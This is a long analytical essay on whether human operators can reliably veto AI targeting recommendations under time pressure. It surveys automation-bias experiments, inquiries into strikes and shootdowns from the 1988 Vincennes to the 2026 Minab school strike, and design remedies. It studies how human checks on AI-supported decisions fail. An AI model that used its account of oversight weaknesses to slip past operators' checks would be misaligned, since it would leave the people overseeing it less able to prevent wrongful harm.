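The groups were so small that the true rates for robot and human advisers could still differ by about 25 percentage points. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. The second recommendation may have been so effective because it always favoured civilians, whom many cadets had wanted to protect from the start.

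No option was objectively correct, so the study doesn't measure automation bias. It is relevant to the veto because the certainty an operator needs depends on how bad each kind of error seems. If an adviser changed how bad those errors seemed, the truck with a 69% chance of being a real target could become acceptable to strike without new evidence from the camera. Some cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but the robot's advice changed about as many answers as the human's did.

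### What a time limit changes

The West Point study can't isolate the effect of the time limit, because its harder rounds also changed how much of the aircraft people could see. A medical study comes closer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in pictures of tissue. The experts judged 20 pictures alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the pictures.

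Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale similar to the weight of advice. The increase was statistically significant but small. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the expert's final answer would be about 30% without the countdown and about 31% with it.

Experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, but they did not reverse more correct judgements. The researchers counted the cases in which an expert had correctly placed a sample above or below 25% tumour cells, an important threshold for a genetic test, and then moved to the wrong side with the AI. There were 19 such cases in 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 in 280 with it. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, but with only 19 cases in each group, chance could explain the difference.

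This 7% rate has the same weakness as the 3.9% for cadets, since the 280 assessments include many in which the AI was right. It may also include changes that the AI didn't cause, because an expert who judges the same difficult picture two weeks later may well give a different answer without any advice.

The AI also made the experts more accurate on average. The countdown increased their mean error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. People who worry about slow human judgement can fairly argue that a good machine may help most when its user is in a hurry.

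Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found something similar in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. After giving a first answer, participants saw the output of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time.

| Time to look | Answers changed | Final accuracy | Loss of accuracy when the system was wrong |
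|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31% |

The last column gives the fall as a share of people's accuracy before the advice. People changed more answers when they had less time, which Hua and colleagues explain without assuming blind trust. People's first answers were worse when they had less time, so an accurate system's advice differed from those answers more often.

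People accepted more of the system's errors when they had less time, 44% compared with 31%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed. The study therefore gives no firm evidence that time pressure makes people accept more errors, but it could easily have missed an increase large enough to matter in a war.

Participants had trouble telling good advice from bad at every speed. The published counts imply that they switched to the system's answer about half the time when it was right and they were wrong, and about two times in five when it was wrong and they were right. They would have reached 92.3% accuracy by accepting every verdict, but they averaged 78.9%. The weak students with a good machine in Douer and Meyer's experiment also did worse than the machine alone.

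Time pressure can also reduce reliance on a machine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, describes a study in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time. In another study, people saw the recommendation first and were less likely to depart from it when hurried. Both results make sense if people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer came first. A drone operator usually sees the machine's recommendation before forming an opinion of the target, so time pressure would probably make the operator more likely to accept it.

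Extra time doesn't always help, either. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and risked losing a £1.50 bonus, while the other read that it was deadly and risked losing £4.50. The people with more to lose took longer over their decisions with the AI but accepted more of its mistakes.

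In the group with less to lose, people who spent longer on a picture were much more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, but this benefit disappeared in the group with more to lose. Johnson concludes that people under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. However, the estimated benefit of extra time and the estimated reduction in that benefit under higher stakes almost exactly cancel out, which suggests that extra time had merely stopped helping. Participants also chose how long to take, and they probably spent longest on the pictures that confused them. A commander therefore can't assume that an operator who takes thirty seconds instead of ten will make a better decision, because that depends on whether the extra time brings new evidence.

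### Why the results differ

The experiments can be roughly compared by the share of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice. The figures for aircraft and faces are estimates from the published counts, and those for the invented disease are for the typical participant.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | about 50% | about 10% |
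| Aircraft, civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | about 50% | about 26–35% |
| Faces (Hua and colleagues) | 8% | about 40% |
| Invented disease, lower stakes (Johnson) | 30% | 58% |
| Invented disease, higher stakes (Johnson) | 30% | 67% |

The difference between 10% and 67% would matter greatly in the earlier road example, where 80 of 260 recommendations were for harmless vehicles. Suppose an operator working alone would recognise 60 of those 80 as harmless. Giving up 10% of these correct judgements would leave 54 vetoes and 26 wrongful strikes, while giving up two-thirds would leave 20 vetoes and 60 wrongful strikes.

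The difficulty of the task explains part of the spread in these results. When the face recognition system was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had answered "definitely". The students in the drone simulation who kept their answers had also been more confident than those who changed them. A blurred infrared picture makes the software err more often and also makes the operator less sure of any objection.

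People also did better when they could check the advice. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, which they could use to work out the right answer in the easier rounds. In the face and drone experiments, the faces or symbols had disappeared by the time the advice arrived, so participants could only compare it with their memory. An operator with live video can look again, if the picture is clear enough. None of the studies gave participants a separate source of information, such as a report from a soldier beside the road.

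Feedback probably matters too, although none of these experiments compared people who received it with people who didn't. The students in the drone simulation never learned that the robot was guessing. In the experiment with blue and orange displays, people saw after every attempt how far off they and the machine had been, so they could learn how much to trust the machine. Armies would find it hard to give operators this kind of feedback on real strikes.

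Experience of the task seems to protect people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four, all of which tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak bias, while much of the strong evidence came from paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome and good reason to hurry. Among the pathologists, those with more years of experience relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while working with it relied on it more, so an operator's confidence is not a reliable sign of independent judgement.

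People may also leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected out of laziness, and this could affect experts as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An operator who can approve a strike with one button but has to call a commander to refuse it faces a similar temptation to approve it.

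### Conditions missing from the experiments

The machines in these studies were wrong far more often than an army would expect. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a targeting system made one mistake in a hundred recommendations, an operator might approve dozens of correct strikes before seeing a wrong recommendation. The aircraft test had only ten rounds, so it can't show how alert a cadet would be after a week of good advice.

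The researchers also did not test serving drone crews. Cadets and pathologists are closer to them than online volunteers are, but cadets have never had to approve a real strike, and pathologists examine tissue that does not move. A crew also includes a commander who may be impatient and analysts who may have already agreed with the machine, whereas a participant alone at a computer can reject advice without contradicting a superior.

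In nearly all of these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's recommendation. This makes the effect of the recommendation easy to measure, but it also gives participants an answer to defend. A drone operator who sees the recommendation first may never form a separate opinion, so the experiments provide little evidence about how many mistakes that operator would miss.

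Participants also had to choose one answer or the other and couldn't hold, which is often the best choice for an unsure operator. A person who switched to the robot's answer with 48% confidence might have preferred to wait for a better picture. The results also don't show how an operator on the loop would behave, because no attack went ahead when a participant failed to answer in time.

The aircraft test measured only whether people follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that it could not measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. A drone crew makes this error when it overlooks a child by the roadside because the software did not draw a box around the child.

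The pictures in the aircraft, face and tissue experiments didn't change after the participant answered. A drone operator may correctly approve a strike on an army truck and then have five seconds to notice that a bus has pulled up beside it. To measure how often people catch such a change, researchers would have to alter the scene after the approval and count how many participants call off the strike.

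## What real strikes and shootdowns show about human checks

People in real operations face fear, differences in rank and changing situations, which the experiments leave out. But nobody controls the conditions, and armed forces mostly investigate decisions that killed the wrong people. These inquiries are still the best evidence of how people use the power to refuse, particularly when an inquiry records how long the person had to decide.

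### Patriot missiles, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi missiles. Its software classified the Tornado, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at the Patriot crew. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

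The crew had the final say on whether to fire. In a 2004 summary of its board of inquiry's findings, Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted that they had followed the rules for self-defence. The board blamed several earlier decisions. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. Training had taught the crew to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft, but if the crew had faced a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

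The Tornado's failure to reply must have looked like confirmation that it was a missile. But silence is weaker evidence the more often friendly aircraft fail to reply. A missile never replies, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 divided by the share of friendly aircraft that stay silent. If 2% do, the ratio is 50 and silence is strong evidence, but if half do, the ratio is only 2. The board of inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that identification by transponder had performed very poorly during the war.

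On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the events that led to the launch in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, the unit kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they could fire. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once, although on Scharre's account the officer thought there was still a decision to make.

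The Defense Science Board pointed to the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose each sortie passed one battery once, and the software mistook one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would then give about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. A crew could use this system for weeks before getting a false warning, and then have a minute to recognise that it was false.

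### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, picked up the airliner almost immediately. The crew decided it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

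The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports the account, often repeated, of a crew that overruled a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew reported to Rogers that it was descending and had sent a code associated with F-14s. According to the inquiry, an operator had probably left the code reader pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

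However, Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, noted when reviewing the inquiry that the system could not identify an aircraft's type, so people had to make that judgement. Under standing orders, aircraft coming from Iran were first labelled "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew misread accurate measurements rather than rejecting a correct recommendation, so telling them to trust the computer would not have helped someone who was misreading its altitude figures. Crowe suggested looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

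Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He first meant to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held until it was about ten miles away while the ship broadcast warnings. The altitude reports he heard during that time were wrong, so waiting made the aircraft look more dangerous. Someone in the control room called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The attack went ahead even though the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same aircraft on radar and judged it no threat.

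Fogarty's team blamed much of the error on stress and "scenario fulfillment". After the crew heard "F-14", they unconsciously fitted later information to that identification. In the Patriot cases, the software misidentified the aircraft.

### Uruzgan, 2010, and Kabul, 2021

In the next two cases, people had hours instead of minutes, and no machine recommended a target. They misjudged drone video and passed the misjudgement on to one another. These cases show how well long human observation works without a machine recommendation, but they can't show how operators treat one.

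On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for about three and a half hours. An American special forces team on the ground some distance away expected an attack. The crew took cold spots on the passengers' chests as a sign of hidden weapons. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children near one of the vehicles. The crew objected, asking why the analysts were so quick to call out children but not rifles. The description changed from "children" to "adolescents", and the crew remarked that a teenager with a weapon could fight too. The ground commander came to believe that the people in the convoy were men of fighting age, and approved a helicopter strike. It killed as many as 23 civilians.

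Several people could have stopped the strike. The commander could have refused, the crew could have passed on the analysts' warning in full, and officers at two command posts could have asked why a convoy supposedly about to attack had turned away. By the time of the strike, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the troops. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, concluded that the commander did not understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The helicopter crews, who had a closer view, did veto further fire, but only after the first missiles, when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and suspected that there were women among the survivors.

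The US military watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for about eight hours before the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, and mistook him for an Islamic State fighter. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and around 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Ahmadi drove such a car. Analysts saw him carry a laptop case and load water containers, and took his cargo for explosives. Each stop gave them more video to interpret, but to learn who he was they would have had to ask his employer or someone else who knew him.

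Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before launch. He told reporters that the child was easy to miss unless a viewer was looking for one. Two minutes is several times as long as a person needs to notice a change on a screen, so lack of time doesn't explain the error. The crew and the commanders were watching a car they believed held a bomb.

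CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had given a later warning, seconds before the missile hit, of civilians in the area, possibly including children inside the car. The missile was already in flight over a crowded neighbourhood, and the crew would have struggled to find a safe place to divert it. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. Said found no violation of the laws of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing belief) and breakdowns in communication.

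The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes weaken the case that the veto is indispensable, because trained people in both cases had a live picture and hours to use it, and still struck civilians. They also suggest that slowing a machine down may not be enough. If a machine had proposed Ahmadi's car as a target, the crew would have had one more reason to believe what they already believed.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week, and the building was full of children, according to Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total. The strike did not involve a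 drone, and no operator had a machine's recommendation to refuse. Planners had put a fixed site on a target list, so the people who could have refused were the reviewers and commanders who approved the list.

Military investigators had concluded by 11 March that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Two officials confirmed this preliminary finding in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). But the Pentagon had not published its report by late October, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the November elections. Most public information therefore comes from unnamed officials, satellite pictures and journalists' reconstructions.

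The evidence of outdated data is the strongest. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. For almost seven years, the military held the correct information where the people choosing targets would not see it.

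Human review took place, but it was hurried. Sources cited in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to Erfan, Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no official with that job looked at the Minab site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

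Whether software contributed is much less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System to build and check its target lists, which turned hours of staff work into minutes. In March, Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, as Common Dreams reported. Published accounts give different answers to the first question:

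| Account | Software's part |
|---|---|
| EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg | Maven recommended the site |
| Erfan, summarising Bloomberg | Staff relied on Maven, and some expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not |
| Cohen | A database did warn of old intelligence, and commanders went ahead |
| Semafor | Humans were to blame, not AI |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final decision. A human final decision would be compatible with every row of the table. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for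 finding faults in it.

Two of the accounts seem to contradict each other, but they may concern different software. In one, staff waited for a warning that never came, while in the other, commanders ignored warnings they received. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the ignored alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. An alert that a file is old also doesn't show whether the site is a school. If many files on Iran carried the same alert, hurried commanders could have come to see it as routine.

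If CNN's sources are right, people overruled a correct machine warning in the Minab strike. This is close to the reverse of the usual worry about AI targeting, although the pace that AI made possible may have contributed to their decision. Palantir later gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes suggest that such a check was feasible, but not that its absence caused the strike.

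Slow review by people has failed in much the same way. In May 1999, American bombs meant for a Yugoslav arms agency hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had the agency's correct street address but used a flawed method to locate it on a map, and their databases still placed the embassy at its old site. An opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram compares the two strikes and notes that target lists in 1999 took thousands of analysts days or weeks, with lawyers reviewing every step. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that one intelligence officer had doubted the target and tried to raise the problem, but no one stopped the attack. The long review didn't help when every reviewer used the same faulty records and the one person who suspected a mistake had no veto.

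### What Congress heard in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard evidence on military AI, with Minab as part of the context. The commission is a body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions that AI supports.

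The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The Carnegie witness, Steven Feldstein, had earlier told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the Iran war was unique in its scale, especially the scale of AI targeting with Maven. No witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not establish what the software had done at Minab. The hearing's warning fits the reports of bypassed alerts, but it would fit equally well if Maven had played no part.

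Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This could be true of Minab, where the reported failure was that the people making the final decision either did not know the site had changed or proceeded despite a warning that they should check.

### Israel's Lavender system

The best-known figure for a hurried check comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

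On those figures, the machine would have marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would catch only the women among them. It would never catch a civilian man whose name, phone or pattern of contacts resembled a militant's. Even a two-minute check of this kind could miss him, because knowing a target's sex does little to reveal the machine's likely mistakes.

The enemy also doesn't seem to have forced the reported pace. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for 20 analysts. That is slow in a war, but checking a name on a list is less urgent than responding to a missile approaching a ship. There may be little time to strike a particular house, but analysts can check in advance the evidence that its occupant is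 a fighter.

The Israeli army disputes the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post. But Just Security still cites reporting that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

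No public record shows how long reviewers took, so the 20 seconds remains a claim by unnamed officers that the army denies. If reviewers rushed, the individual check failed, but if commanders accepted a low level of confidence, even a careful reviewer might have approved many wrong names because they met the standard. For a person on the list by mistake, a stricter standard could have mattered more than a slower reviewer. This supports the view that much of the control over a strike comes before anyone sees the recommendation.

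### The errors compared

The cases fit no simple rule about time.

| Case | Time available | What the machine contributed | Main human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | About 1 minute | A false identification | Trusted it |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Very little | A false identification | Trusted it, and misjudged the firing mode |
| Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Correct measurements but no aircraft type | Misread them |
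| Uruzgan | About 3½ hours | No recommendation | Played down warnings, and missed what the convoy's turn meant |
| Kabul | About 8 hours | No recommendation | Kept a false belief, and missed a child |
| Minab | Minutes for work that once took hours | Disputed, but reportedly included alerts about old data | Trusted an old record and bypassed the alerts |
| Lavender | Reportedly 20 seconds, which the army disputes | Reportedly 10% false identifications | Possibly trusted them |

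The two Patriot cases are the clearest examples of people wrongly trusting a machine, because official investigators established that the identification was false and that people acted on it. None of the cases shows as clearly that people wrongly overrode a correct recommendation. The Vincennes crew had no such recommendation, and the alerts before Minab were prompts to check again rather than to refuse. These incidents therefore give less support to the claim that people dangerously ignore good machines than one would expect from how often the Vincennes is cited for it.

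Missed changes are more common, and they happen on very different timescales. The Tornado's path would have changed within seconds. The child in Kabul appeared two minutes before launch, the convoy in Uruzgan turned away well before the strike, and the school in Minab had been separate from the military compound for about a decade. Only the Tornado's change was too fast for a person to deal with. Catching the others required someone to act on what had changed, which in Uruzgan meant asking how the turn affected the case for a supposed attack, and in Minab meant comparing an old picture with a new one.

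The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes went wrong after hours of watching, but they don't show that extra time is useless, because the mistakes that crews correct while watching don't lead to strikes. Suppose a crew makes 100 wrong identifications, and an hour of watching corrects 90 of them. Investigators would examine only the ten that led to strikes, and in all ten the hour of watching made no difference.

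### Vetoes that leave no record

The same distortion affects any estimate of how often operators catch a machine's errors. When an operator refuses a wrong recommendation, nobody dies, and there is usually nothing to investigate. Suppose the public learns of one wrongful strike in ten. Ten known cases would then mean 100 wrongful strikes. That total could come from an army whose operators caught 900 of 1,000 wrong recommendations (90%), or from one whose operators caught only 10 of 110 (9%).

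A few successful refusals are public. In Syria, a crew steered a missile into an empty field when a motorcycle approached, but they were reacting to a change in the scene, not to bad advice from software. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in 2025 about two errors that were closer to a false machine recommendation. In one, translation software confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment", which could have put people who were talking about money on a target list. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, and the officer noticed it only because he happened to be there. In the other, a spreadsheet of about 1,000 pupils taking school exams had been attached to several people's files as evidence against them. The officer caught both errors by looking at the original material, which someone relying on the machine's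 summary would not have had to open.

The most famous refusal of a machine's warning came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. He also had a second source to wait for, since ground radar would have shown real missiles a little later. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably misled the satellites. The story became widely known only in the 1990s. If a refusal that important could stay secret for years, a drone operator's refusal to strike an ordinary truck can easily never become known.

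Published successes are also a selected group. Armed forces have a reason to release video of a crew sparing a motorcyclist, but much less reason to disclose a near miss that reveals a fault in their software. Admirable refusals are more likely to become public than timid ones. When an operator rejects a correct recommendation, a real target escapes and the army may never find out. There will be no inquiry unless the target later kills someone, so incident records understate both wrongful and successful refusals.

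Laboratory tests of the software can't fill this gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that existing evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people work with them under stress and time pressure within a hierarchy. Military records may not fill it either. When journalists and others asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Counting how often people refused the software's recommendations would require a record of which strikes it recommended.

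## What helps an operator refuse well under time pressure

Without a record of refused recommendations, an army can't tell from its own strikes whether a new screen or drill helps its operators. For now, most of the evidence on remedies comes from simulations, hospitals and online puzzles. A remedy is worth adopting only if it helps operators reject wrong recommendations without making them reject many good ones. It also has to fit the time available, which was about half a minute in the opening scene.

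### What silence means

If the operator does not respond, a drone with an operator in the loop does not fire, but one with an operator on the loop does. Neither rule gives the operator more time to decide.

An early experiment compared vetoing a strike with ordering one. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated armed drones at once. For three participants, the computer fired automatically unless they vetoed the strike during a countdown of up to 30 seconds. The other nine had to give the order to fire. During the mission, messages removed some targets from the list, and striking one of them was an error.

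The participants made eight such errors, seven of them in the busier of their two sessions. Each person had roughly three chances to make the error in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rate was about 19% in the busy session and 4% in the quiet one. According to the study's summary, firing by default led to more wrongful strikes, but the difference between versions was not statistically significant. People who did everything by hand also tended to make more errors. With three people per version, the experiment is weak evidence about defaults and somewhat better evidence that a high tempo is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people supervising several drones did better when the machine needed their consent to act than when it acted unless they stopped it.

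More recent evidence, though not about weapons, shows that people correct fewer of a machine's mistakes when correcting them takes extra work. Refusing a strike should therefore be at least as easy as approving one. It is easiest when the operator can refuse by doing nothing.

This default lets some real targets escape. Suppose time runs out on ten recommendations, each with the earlier 69% chance of being right. If the operator's silence means "do not fire", about seven real targets get away and three harmless vehicles are spared. If a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a correct strike does good, the army loses 7 units of value and avoids 27 units of harm. The balance is different when a ship is defending itself against incoming missiles, and silence can reasonably mean "fire" there.

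### Judging before seeing the label

Another remedy is to hide the machine's label and score until the operator has recorded a judgement. The operator then has an opinion to compare with the recommendation.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the order of advice on members of the public. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying on-screen rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw timers, including one that allowed 60 seconds per alien.

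| Condition | Seconds per alien | Poor advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

With the timer, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and reduced the acceptance of poor advice by 15 percentage points, but overall accuracy was about the same. "Poor advice" includes the second-best medicines, which earned half marks. Swaroop and colleagues reasonably conclude that showing the advice first was better for people in a hurry. A strike is different because following bad advice can be much worse than ignoring good advice, so reducing the acceptance of bad advice may be worth some delay. But 14 seconds is longer than the operator's entire look at the truck. The delay may be shorter in other tasks,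 since an earlier study that Swaroop and colleagues cite found no difference in time between the two orders.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 study of emergency medicine, 35 clinicians decided whether injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to a spoken report that averaged 91 seconds and had another 30 seconds to finish. The AI's recommendation appeared only at the end of the report, when most clinicians had already chosen an answer. They were right about 56% of the time without AI and 64–68% of the time with it. The odds of a correct decision with AI were 1.8 times those without it, and the clinicians took no measurable extra time.

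A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. An early judgement seems to have protected the clinicians from these. In 31 cases a clinician had already answered correctly when a wrong recommendation appeared, and only two of these answers changed. In another 12 cases the clinician first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and six of those answers were wrong. The comparison is rough, because clinicians probably waited longest on the cases they found hardest.

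An early judgement also made good advice less useful. In 66 cases, clinicians gave a wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected only 15 of those answers. In a third of all cases with a recommendation, they had moved on before it appeared. The study had no group that saw the recommendation first, so it can't show that the order caused the improvement. The display also summarised the patient's condition, which may have helped.

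Only some people need the delay. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of poor advice early in a session usually continued to do so. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were 70% accurate when they answered first and 55% accurate when they saw the advice first. The others gained no accuracy from answering first. An army could use a simulator to identify the operators who rely on the label and hide it only from them, though neither of these studies involved weapons.

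### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An explanation should give the operator something to check. If the screen shows "gun on truck bed" with an arrow, the operator knows where to look and may notice that the object is actually a pipe. But a plausible explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examines small drones that search for missing people, with software that explained each change of behaviour, such as flying lower because of mist. In an early trial with 26 students, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. A clear explanation can also be wrong. In one scenario, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

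After hearing from the students, the researchers put the relevant video frame beside the explanation. This is a sensible change for a weapon too, because the operator can check a picture faster than a paragraph. They also showed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. That would be risky on an armed drone, because the operator would have the least to check when the software was confident and wrong.

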